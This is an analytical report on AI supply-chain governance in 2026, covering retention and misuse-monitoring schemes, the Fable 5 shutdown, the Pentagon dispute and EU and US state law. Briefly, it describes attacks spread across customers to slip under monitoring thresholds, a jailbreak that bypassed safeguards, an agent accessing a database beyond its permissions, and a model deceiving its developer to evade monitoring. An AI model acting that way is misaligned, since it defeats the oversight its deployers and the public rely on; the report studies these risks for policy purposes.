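A bank that has set its Bedrock account to zero retention gets an error if it calls Fable, but it can still use Opus 4.8 with nothing stored. The rule for OpenAI's models on Bedrock is lighter. AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, and checks it automatically.

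Zero data retention also has exceptions. Even for customers with zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse, because the law requires it to report them. Some features, such as stored files and saved conversations, keep data until the customer deletes it, whatever the retention setting. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers on particular models after written notice. In some of those cases, the stored text stays encrypted and human reviewers cannot read it unless the law requires otherwise. But if OpenAI is investigating or trying to prevent a severe risk, its staff may read whatever the classifiers flag.

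By December the two labs' policies were closer than they had seemed from the August headlines. Both Anthropic and OpenAI keep data by default and make exceptions for approved customers. The main difference is that Anthropic's default removed a privacy option customers already had.

### How the new systems work

Suppose the British bank uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with its own assistant on Claude.

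1. An employee sends a request. Classifiers check it immediately, as they would for any customer.
2. A copy of the request and answer goes into the bank's own cloud storage, encrypted with the bank's keys. The bank sets the access rules and pays for the storage.
3. Automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic, looking for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, stolen logins, and agents that exceed their instructions.
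4. When they find a worrying pattern they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses, and the bank's security team collects it.
5. The bank looks up the original text in its own storage and decides what to do.

According to Pogorelec, no employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the text, and neither company uses it to train models or classifiers. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider runs the whole process inside its own systems. When the bank buys directly from Anthropic, Anthropic runs the detection. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes the security chief of Wells Fargo, one of the banks that helped with the design, as saying that the bank keeps custody of the data while Anthropic operates the detection.

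Customers can choose the parts they want. For instance, a company could keep its logs in its own storage without choosing fully automated review.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is similar, but OpenAI learns a little more about detected risks. The text is kept in the customer's storage or OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that when the system detects a risk, the customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI can act on that information, for example by restricting the account, and a customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can choose to send it the text.

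Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* is much vaguer about what Anthropic itself learns. It says that flags go directly to the customer, whose staff "take it from there". If the lab doesn't receive even a category and severity, it could go months without knowing that its model had helped with an attack. This seems quite possible on Bedrock, because all the data stays within AWS.

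Speaking in August about OpenAI's version, Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said he thinks such systems are perfectly feasible but hard for outsiders to verify, according to CBINews' *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He also pointed out that zero retention moves the investigative work to the customer without reducing it. A large bank already has a team for this, but a small law firm that qualified for the same privacy terms might have nobody who knew what to do with a Safety Case.

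### What they might miss

#### Attacks spread across customers

Say an attacker has stolen logins from ten companies and sends 30 suspicious requests through each. If the monitoring raises an alarm at 100 requests per company, none of the ten sets it off, though someone who could see all ten accounts would count 300. If four of the companies used Bedrock, AWS could in principle count 120 and raise the alarm, but only if it compared different customers' traffic, and neither AWS nor Anthropic has said that AWS does this. Lowering the threshold to 30 would catch the attacker but probably also flag a lot of innocent employees.

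The labs could recover some of this without reading any text. OpenAI might notice that ten customers had alerts in the same category in one week, and ask them to compare what they saw. But it couldn't tell from category and severity alone whether the requests were worded similarly, which would be the best clue that one person sent them all.

#### Customers who are the problem

The customer is probably the best company to alert about a stolen login or an employee's misuse, since it knows its own staff and wants the misuse stopped. But if the customer itself is the attacker, perhaps through a front company, the alert under the Safety Case goes to the attacker. Anthropic reduces this risk by limiting the arrangement to organisations it considers eligible, and the classifiers on single requests still apply to everyone. The remaining danger is mostly that a department in a respectable company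 misuses the system and its managers have reasons not to report what they find.

#### Faults in the model

If a bank's Claude agent breaks into a database it had no permission to use, the bank can switch the agent off, but only Anthropic can retrain Claude. Under the June rule, Anthropic's reviewers might have read the record of the incident themselves, at least for traffic they could reach, but now they depend on the bank to tell them. The bank may be reluctant to share details of a security failure with a supplier, particularly if the record contains customers' data. Anthropic also can't use the flagged text to improve its classifiers, so it may be slower to fix a detector that keeps missing problems or raising false alarms.

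### How customers changed the rule

Anthropic says it designed the new system with more than 100 customers, and that its discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, an industry group, worked on a big bank's requirements for who holds the data and the keys, what the automated review can access, and when a human may look.

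Anthropic announced the reversal only 13 days after OpenAI's announcement, but it was almost certainly working on the change already, because it would be difficult to consult 100 companies in that time. Competition from OpenAI may well have affected the timing, or the decision to offer zero retention before the new system was ready.

The customers were in a good bargaining position because anyone who disliked the June rule could stay on Opus 4.8 and keep zero retention. Opus 4.8 was weaker than Fable but good enough for much office work, and Anthropic lost sales of its new model when customers stayed with the old one. By the five tests of leverage, big customers had both a motive to press Anthropic and an easy exit.

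The cloud providers had their own reasons to want a change, as the June rule threatened to make Bedrock little more than another way of buying from Anthropic. AWS (2026) says it built the new safeguards in partnership with Anthropic, and AWS now has a bigger role than it had before the dispute. Until June, it stored and read nothing on Bedrock. It now keeps every Fable request for up to 30 days by default, runs the detection and employs the people who review flagged text. AWS has taken over a safety job that Anthropic wanted for itself, although AWS sells rival models and knows less than Anthropic about how Claude fails.

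Anthropic kept its main principle, that something must check many requests together, but gave up custody of the data and, for eligible customers, its right to read flagged text. Customers pressed on those points because they worried about confidentiality. In the customer statements that Anthropic published, no one asks for better detection of attacks on other people.

Outsiders who do care about such attacks may therefore have a way to act. A bank's security team now holds evidence that no one could see before, except perhaps the lab. A large customer, or an industry group like the one that helped design the system, could agree to report confirmed cases to the lab with the confidential parts removed. Banks already have experience sharing information about fraud, and a group of 20 banks might be able to insist on such a scheme more easily than a regulator could write one.

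### A safeguard weakened, or made usable

The best evidence that Anthropic weakened its safeguard is its own argument for the June rule. It argued then, and still says, that checking each request separately and then discarding it isn't enough. From 1 September, eligible customers could use Fable with no stored data, which left only the separate checks. Customer-controlled storage didn't become available for nearly 12 weeks, and customers who haven't moved to it still have only those checks. Some of Anthropic's largest customers have therefore been using its strongest public model without the cross-request review that the company says is important.

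According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the temporary offer covers only customers' own internal business applications, although some products built on Claude may extend it to their customers. Anthropic can also withdraw the offer, including in response to misuse. Someone is unlikely to plan a biological attack with a bank's internal assistant. Misuse by a thief with a stolen login is much more likely, and Anthropic gave that case as one reason for storing data.

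The more favourable view starts from what regulated customers had before June, which was zero retention and no review of their text across requests. A rule that these customers refuse to accept doesn't protect them. Imagine 100 regulated companies, each of which suffers one attempt to misuse its account over many requests (all the numbers here are invented):

| | June rule | Customer-controlled storage |
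|---|---|---|
| Companies that accept it | 30 | 90 |
| Share of attempts that the review catches | 80% | 60% |
| Attempts caught | 24 | 54 |

If the companies that refuse use something with no such review, customer-controlled storage is the better safeguard unless its detection rate falls below about 27%. This assumption slightly overstates the advantage of customer-controlled storage, because a company that refused Fable and stayed on Opus 4.8 would give a thief a less capable model to misuse.

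The favourable view is probably right when the problem is a stolen login or a runaway agent at a single company. The bank is well placed to recognise the problem, and many banks would never have agreed to the June rule. But Anthropic probably has given up something useful against attackers who work through many companies at once, and the loss will matter more as models get better at running long attacks. Outsiders can't tell how much it has lost, because neither lab's announcement gives a detection rate or a number of confirmed cases.

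The zero-retention offer on Bedrock ends on 31 December. AWS then plans to keep eligible customers' Fable traffic for up to 30 days, with an option for customers to use their own storage and keys. If the offer is extended again, the customers with the most bargaining power will still be avoiding the review that Anthropic called necessary in June.

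## Who can withhold or withdraw a model

Monitoring can catch only people who already have a model. Companies and governments can also keep the model away from them, in four ways:

- Withholding a release: the lab trains a model but doesn't sell it.
- Limiting access: only chosen users get the model, such as organisations that the lab has vetted.
- Cutting off one customer: everyone else keeps the model.
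- Withdrawing a model: nobody can use it any more, including customers who rely on it.

| | Lab | Cloud provider | Software vendor | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold a release | Can decide alone | Can decline to sell the model | Can leave it out of its product | Can order it if a law gives it the power |
| Limit access | Chooses the users | Can apply a list on its own service | Can offer it to some customers only | Can exclude a group, such as foreigners |
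| Cut off one customer | Can do so where it runs the model | Can do so on its own service | Can do so in its own product | Can use sanctions or export controls |
| Withdraw a model | Can do so where it runs the model, but needs clouds to remove their copies | Only from its own service | Only from its own product | Can order the lab to do it, if the lab is in its jurisdiction |

Withholding is the easiest of the four to enforce, because no customer depends on the model yet. Withdrawal is the hardest, because a developer cannot withdraw published weights and may be unable to withdraw a closed model that a customer has installed on its own network.

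### The June 2026 shutdown

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5, which the German broadcaster DW reported was mostly restricted to vetted organisations. Fable 5 is built on Mythos 5, which is the stronger of the two at cybersecurity, so anyone who defeated Fable 5's safeguards might get some of the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted users.

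The next day, a well-known figure claimed on X to have done that. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, reports that by several accounts this was the first export control aimed at particular AI models rather than chips.

Export-control law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the directive covered foreigners there too. Fortune (2026) reported that it also covered Anthropic's non-citizen employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* reports that the directive didn't order a general shutdown. But a request to a model normally identifies the customer's account, not the user's citizenship. According to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable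 5* (2026), Anthropic concluded that it couldn't check nationalities in real time and disabled both models for everyone that evening.

Anthropic could revoke access directly wherever it ran the models itself. On Bedrock, AWS runs its own copies, so Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke access there. Amazon had little reason to refuse, since it is also an American company and the government was behind the request. In a dispute between only the two companies, Anthropic would have to rely on its contract.

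The government was concerned about a jailbreak that bypassed the safeguards limiting Fable 5's help with tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position. A ban on foreigners was a poor fit for the problem, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. The department probably chose the ban because export controls were the power it had.

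The controls lasted 18 days. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic no longer needed a licence, and access began to return the next day. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5*, Anthropic agreed in exchange to search for security weaknesses and repair them, to contribute to standards for later models, and to tell the government about any malicious activity it finds. These promises are broad, and most describe work Anthropic was already doing in some form. It's hard to tell from them whether the shutdown made the models any safer.

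### What customers could still use

The directive didn't cover Claude Opus 4.8 or Anthropic's other models. Customers could also use competitors' models, including OpenAI's, which were available on Bedrock by then. A business that lost Fable 5 could go back to the model it had used the week before.

Withdrawing a model therefore takes away only the difference between that model and the next best one available. As an invented example, suppose Fable 5 scores 100 on some ability, the best rival model scores 95, Opus 4.8 scores 85, and the best open-weight model scores 75.

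| What the government withdraws | Best model left | Ability lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | The rival's, 95 | 5 |
| Everything Anthropic sells | The rival's, 95 | 5 |
| Fable 5 and the rival's model | Opus 4.8, 85 | 15 |
| Every closed model | The open-weight model, 75 | 25 |

Shutting down all of Anthropic has no more effect than withdrawing Fable 5 alone, although it would disrupt customers far more. Withdrawing one rival model as well triples the effect.

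The June shutdown is weak evidence about how businesses would cope with a longer or later one. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few customers could have built much on it.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic was already in a dispute with another part of the US government, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. US defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses".

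Anthropic agreed to remove most of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. This account comes mostly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

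On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The first threat implies that Claude is dangerous to national security, and the second that it is essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

#### What contractors had to do

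The government's demands varied a lot in scope:

- On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out.
- The same day, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.
- The formal designation in early March was narrower. It barred Anthropic from supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor.
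- A follow-up memo told the Pentagon's departments to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days, and extended the ban to work under defence contracts.

Hegseth's announcement was the biggest threat to the AI supply chain. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all defence contractors, so the announcement, taken literally, would have stopped them from selling Claude, renting computers to Anthropic or investing in it, and no lab could easily survive that.

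The cloud providers didn't cut Anthropic off. Amazon agreed in April to invest more in the company, and cloud marketplaces still brought in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. A California judge had blocked the government's measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March, so the providers didn't have to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon for long. Four technology trade associations also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

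Smaller partners were more nervous. Defence contractors began reviewing their reliance on Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50% to 100%, and its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

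Federal agencies moved even faster. On the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, said it was suspending every Anthropic model on USAi, its AI service for agencies. A shared platform makes it easy to remove a supplier from many offices at once.

#### The two court cases

The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which disagreed.

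| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who might manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Ruling | Unlawful (California district court, 27 August) | Lawful, by 2 to 1 (D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September) |
| Effect now | The court set this designation aside | The Pentagon can remove Claude and bar it from defence work |

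Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that Hegseth had no authority to order the wider boycott. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

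On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

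#### Could Anthropic switch off the Pentagon's Claude?

The Pentagon's main technical argument was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The government didn't rebut evidence in the California case that Anthropic can't do this. Once Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it has no way to access, change or shut down the installed copy, or to read what users type. The usage limits exist only in the contract.

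The D.C. Circuit replied that Anthropic trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems that are "trapped in amber". A lab can't take back a copy it has handed over, but it can decline to supply the next version or train it to behave differently. That power matters little in the first month but a lot after a year. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months, so a customer stuck with an old copy would fall behind quickly.

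The Pentagon also had concerns unrelated to the technology. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Officials took this as a sign that Anthropic might try to interfere. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

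### When labs hold back by choice

Anthropic had limited its strongest models before any government asked it to. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, such as finding flaws in important software. It briefed senior US officials before letting anyone outside the company use Mythos, and later gave government partners access.

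If a model can find thousands of software flaws, a vetted release is meant to give the software's owners time to fix them before attackers get a similar tool. The lab knows who its users are and can remove any of them. But this head start lasts only until a rival lab or an open-weight model catches up, and organisations that aren't on the approved list don't get the model. An attacker could also gain access by stealing a vetted user's login.

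The government's interest in Mythos weakened its case against Anthropic. By mid-April, while the Pentagon was defending its designation in court, Amodei was discussing Mythos with White House officials, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. A lab is harder to pressure when no other lab can match its model.

In November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Models already on sale aren't affected. The company is also trying out a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for AI capabilities research. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) reports that the company separately delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.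 Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

The pause on releases and the delay to training address different risks. A release pause keeps a new ability from outside attackers, but the lab still has the model, which can cause harm even while withheld. An unreleased OpenAI model, for example, was involved in the July attack on Hugging Face. The training delay postpones the ability itself, though probably not by much. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days. Lifland welcomes the original essay but thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China.

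Anthropic alone decides when its filters are good enough to end the release pause. Its competitors can keep releasing models in the meantime, so waiting puts Anthropic at a greater disadvantage and does less good. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants laws that would slow all frontier AI development, and that OpenAI also favours pacing.

### Is one lab a switch for the whole chain?

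On 12 June, the government sent a directive to one company, and two models became unavailable worldwide, including on a cloud service where Anthropic couldn't see the traffic. This supports the claim that an outsider who can influence one lab can turn off a model for every cloud, vendor and deployer that depends on it.

This was partly because Amazon cooperated and partly because no customer had its own copy. The Pentagon did have copies, so a shutdown order to Anthropic would have had no immediate effect there.

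The claim fails when the aim is to stop an activity. If Claude became unavailable, Copilot would route requests to another model. The British bank's employee would still get her draft, probably from GPT, and might not notice the change. The Pentagon could also switch models. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time Anthropic lost its own. Anthropic's refusal therefore kept Claude out of some uses but did not stop the military from using AI for them.

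Replacing a model isn't always quick, though. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests that Claude was built into a lot of software and perhaps that some of the work needed retesting.

A safety regulator can order a shutdown earlier and on weaker evidence when customers can switch to another model the same afternoon, because the order disrupts them little. Officials would hesitate to shut down a bank's only AI supplier, even with good evidence of danger, because doing so would cause chaos. Substitutes therefore make shutdowns more useful for removing one faulty model, though less useful as a threat to end all use of AI.

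Pressure, like safeguards against misuse, works best when it covers all the relevant labs at once. It would have little effect on an ability that a dozen models share.

### The same switch serves political pressure

A government that can force a lab to withdraw an unsafe model can also threaten the lab for other reasons. Within four months, the US government penalised Anthropic for limiting Claude too much, in the Pentagon dispute, and for limiting it too little, in June. The two agencies may each have had reasonable grounds, but such conflicting penalties give a lab an incentive to do whatever officials currently want, whether or not it makes the model safer.

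The Pentagon's defenders can answer that elected governments, not private companies, should make military decisions. Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. She objected to everything it did beyond that, and the record gave her good reason to doubt that officials feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who wrote the memo justifying it emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

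The effect on other labs may be greater than the effect on Anthropic. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar argument for contractors generally. CCIA is one of the trade associations that supported Anthropic in court, so it is not neutral, but the danger is real. A lab's usage limits are one of the few safeguards that still apply after a customer installs its own copy of a model, and a government that can punish a lab for keeping them can remove them across the industry.

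Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such rules would help, though the Pentagon case shows their limits. Procurement law already required a written finding and consideration of milder measures, and the Pentagon conceded that it had made procedural errors, but Anthropic still waited 27 days from Hegseth's announcement for a preliminary injunction. The June controls lasted 18 days and ended after Anthropic agreed to the government's terms. A lab that loses its best model can't wait months for a judge, so a fair process would need a hearing within days.

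## Which companies the law reaches

Most laws assign duties by role, so a company's obligations depend on whether it trains, adapts, sells or uses a model. By contrast, the June export-control directive named one lab.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital software company trains a lab's model a little further on anonymised patient records, using a cloud provider's tools. It builds the resulting model into a product that reads the notes on patients arriving at an emergency department and ranks the patients by urgency. The cloud provider runs the model, the software company sells the product under its own brand, and a public hospital in Spain buys it.

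### The EU AI Act

The Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and fit into many products, and another for finished AI systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text.

#### The lab

Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must write technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

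The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The maker of such a model must also test it against deliberate attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The lab in the example has all these duties. The security duty covers copies of the model in the cloud provider's data centres, so the lab needs a contract that requires the provider to protect them.

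These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue was $33.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so a fine based on this year's turnover could exceed $1 billion.

#### When the vendor becomes a model maker

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model counts as a model maker if the modification takes more than a third as much computing as the original did. The company's duties then cover only what it changed.

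Suppose training the lab's model took 3 × 10^26 operations. The vendor would have to use more than a third of that, 10^26, to cross the threshold. Training on hospital records might take 10^22, which is 10,000 times less. Labs often keep their training figures secret, so the guidelines have a fallback threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk. The vendor would still be more than 300 times below that.

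Almost no software vendor will become a model maker this way. The rule is more relevant to companies that do a lot of their own training on top of an open-weight model.

A small amount of training can greatly change a model's behaviour, for example by removing its refusals. The threshold is based on the amount of training, which is easier to check than how dangerous the model is but only loosely related to it.

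#### The vendor and the hospital

The vendor is still the provider of a high-risk system, because the Act lists software that sorts emergency patients as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives other examples, including software that sorts job applicants' CVs and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

The provider of a high-risk product must manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitable data, keep technical records, design the product so that people can oversee it, and meet standards of accuracy and security. It must assess the product against these rules before selling it, then monitor it and report serious incidents. It also needs a written agreement with each supplier of an important component, including the lab.

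The hospital, as deployer, has lighter duties. It must follow the vendor's instructions, have competent staff oversee the system, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell patients when the system helps make decisions about them. If it finds a serious risk, it must stop using the system and tell the vendor. A public hospital must also assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it.

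According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, modifies it substantially, or starts using another AI system for a high-risk purpose. If the hospital bought an assistant for drafting discharge letters and began using it to rank emergency patients, the hospital would become the provider.

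#### The cloud provider

The Act has no category for a company that only hosts a model. The cloud provider in the example must have a written agreement with the vendor about what it supplies, but it has few other duties under the Act. If it also sells the finished product in its marketplace, it is probably a distributor and must check that the vendor has done the required paperwork. Other laws, such as the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, regulate how cloud providers protect their systems.

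The cloud provider can see the traffic but has the fewest duties under the AI Act. If it noticed that the urgency rankings had become erratic, the Act wouldn't generally require it to tell anyone.

#### The delay

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The law was published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

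| Company | Role under the AI Act | Start of the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Maker of a general-purpose model | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Cloud provider | None as a host, distributor if it resells the product | December 2027 for a distributor |
| Vendor | Provider of a high-risk system | December 2027 |
| Hospital | Deployer of a high-risk system | December 2027 |

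The rules for the listed high-risk uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. The rules for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules are delayed by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. Ranking software might fall into both categories, since it could also count as a medical device. Existing medical-device law applies in the meantime.

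The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, says that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. Companies that follow an official standard can presume they comply with the matching rules. Without one, each vendor has to work out for itself what "accurate" means for a triage tool.

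Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels has only given itself more time. This seems right about the structure of the law, since vendors and hospitals have largely the same duties as before. But a 16-month delay matters when labs release new models every few weeks. Until December 2027, the lab is the only one of the four companies with substantial AI Act duties that regulators can enforce.

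Vendors that sell early also get an advantage, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems on the market before the deadline until their makers significantly change the design. Systems for public authorities must still comply eventually. A vendor could launch in November 2027 and avoid most of the rules for some time. It's unclear whether switching to a new model would count as a significant change.

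The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole authority over certain AI systems, including some built into very large online platforms, according to netlaw.bg's *The EU's AI Act Is Already Changing*. The original Act already let the Office supervise a system whose maker also made the underlying model. One regulator can therefore examine both a Google assistant and the Gemini model it is built on, while the AI Office oversees only the model in the hospital's product and Spanish authorities oversee the rest.

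### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which starts on 1 January 2027, regulate only the companies that train the most powerful models. The two laws have nearly the same definitions, set out in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations, including later training | Same |
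| Large frontier developer | Frontier developer with over $500 million in revenue the previous year, including affiliates | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can seek these penalties | State attorney general | State attorney general |

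A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework in which it explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles risks from using its models internally. It must publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of its internal risk assessments. It must not mislead the public about any of this. Smaller frontier developers must publish a simpler report and disclose incidents.

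SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who report serious dangers and lets those employees sue over violations, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). In New York, large developers must also register with the Department of Financial Services, which opened registration in November. The attorney general set up an enforcement unit the same month, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

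#### Which of the four companies they cover

In the hospital case, the law covers only the lab. The hospital and the vendor haven't trained a frontier model, and the cloud provider doesn't become a developer by hosting one. The law would cover Amazon, Google and Microsoft as developers of their own models if training those models took enough computing power.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a report when it "deploys" a new frontier model, meaning that it makes the model available to a third party. Read literally, this would require Google to publish a report on Claude when it sells Claude on Google Cloud, while a cloud provider that trained no frontier models could sell Claude without publishing one. A court would probably read the duty as covering only a developer's own models.

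These laws also address harms very different from a bad triage decision. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime, or escaped its controllers. If the hospital's product sent 60 seriously ill patients home, these laws probably would not cover the resulting harm.

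#### Incidents that the laws miss

Developers don't have to report every theft of a frontier model's weights, because a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer's safety framework has to describe how it protects "unreleased" weights, so the developer could argue that the framework needn't cover the copies of released models that cloud providers hold. The EU's security duty isn't limited to unreleased weights.

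It's also doubtful whether OpenAI would have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face. Nobody died, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can be reportable even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI was running a test of hacking ability, so lawyers could argue either way.

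The penalties are small too. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. The laws probably work mainly by making safety commitments public and enforceable, since a company that ignores its own framework is breaking the law.

#### Attempts to override state law

The federal government opposes state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In an executive order, President Trump argued that 50 sets of rules would stifle innovation and be hardest on start-ups, as UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* describes. An executive order can't repeal a state law, though, so only Congress or the courts can override one.

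In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would block some state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that it would override state laws on AI development. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be obvious targets, so states could lose their authority over AI labs while still being able to regulate how hospitals use AI.

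Congress hadn't passed a law of this kind by mid-November, and the Democrats who won control in the midterms want more regulation. Illinois has passed its own version with additional requirements. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that the three laws could become a national standard in practice. The counterargument is that each new state adds another deadline and regulator. To limit duplication, New York lets its regulator accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, if one is ever created.

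### When a model changes its brand

Selling a model under another name shows how differently these laws work.

| What happens | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor sells a lab's model inside its own product | The lab is responsible for the model and the vendor for the product | Only the lab has duties |
| A vendor trains the model slightly further | Same, though the vendor must account for its changes to a high-risk product | Probably only the lab, but it's unclear who reports on the new version |
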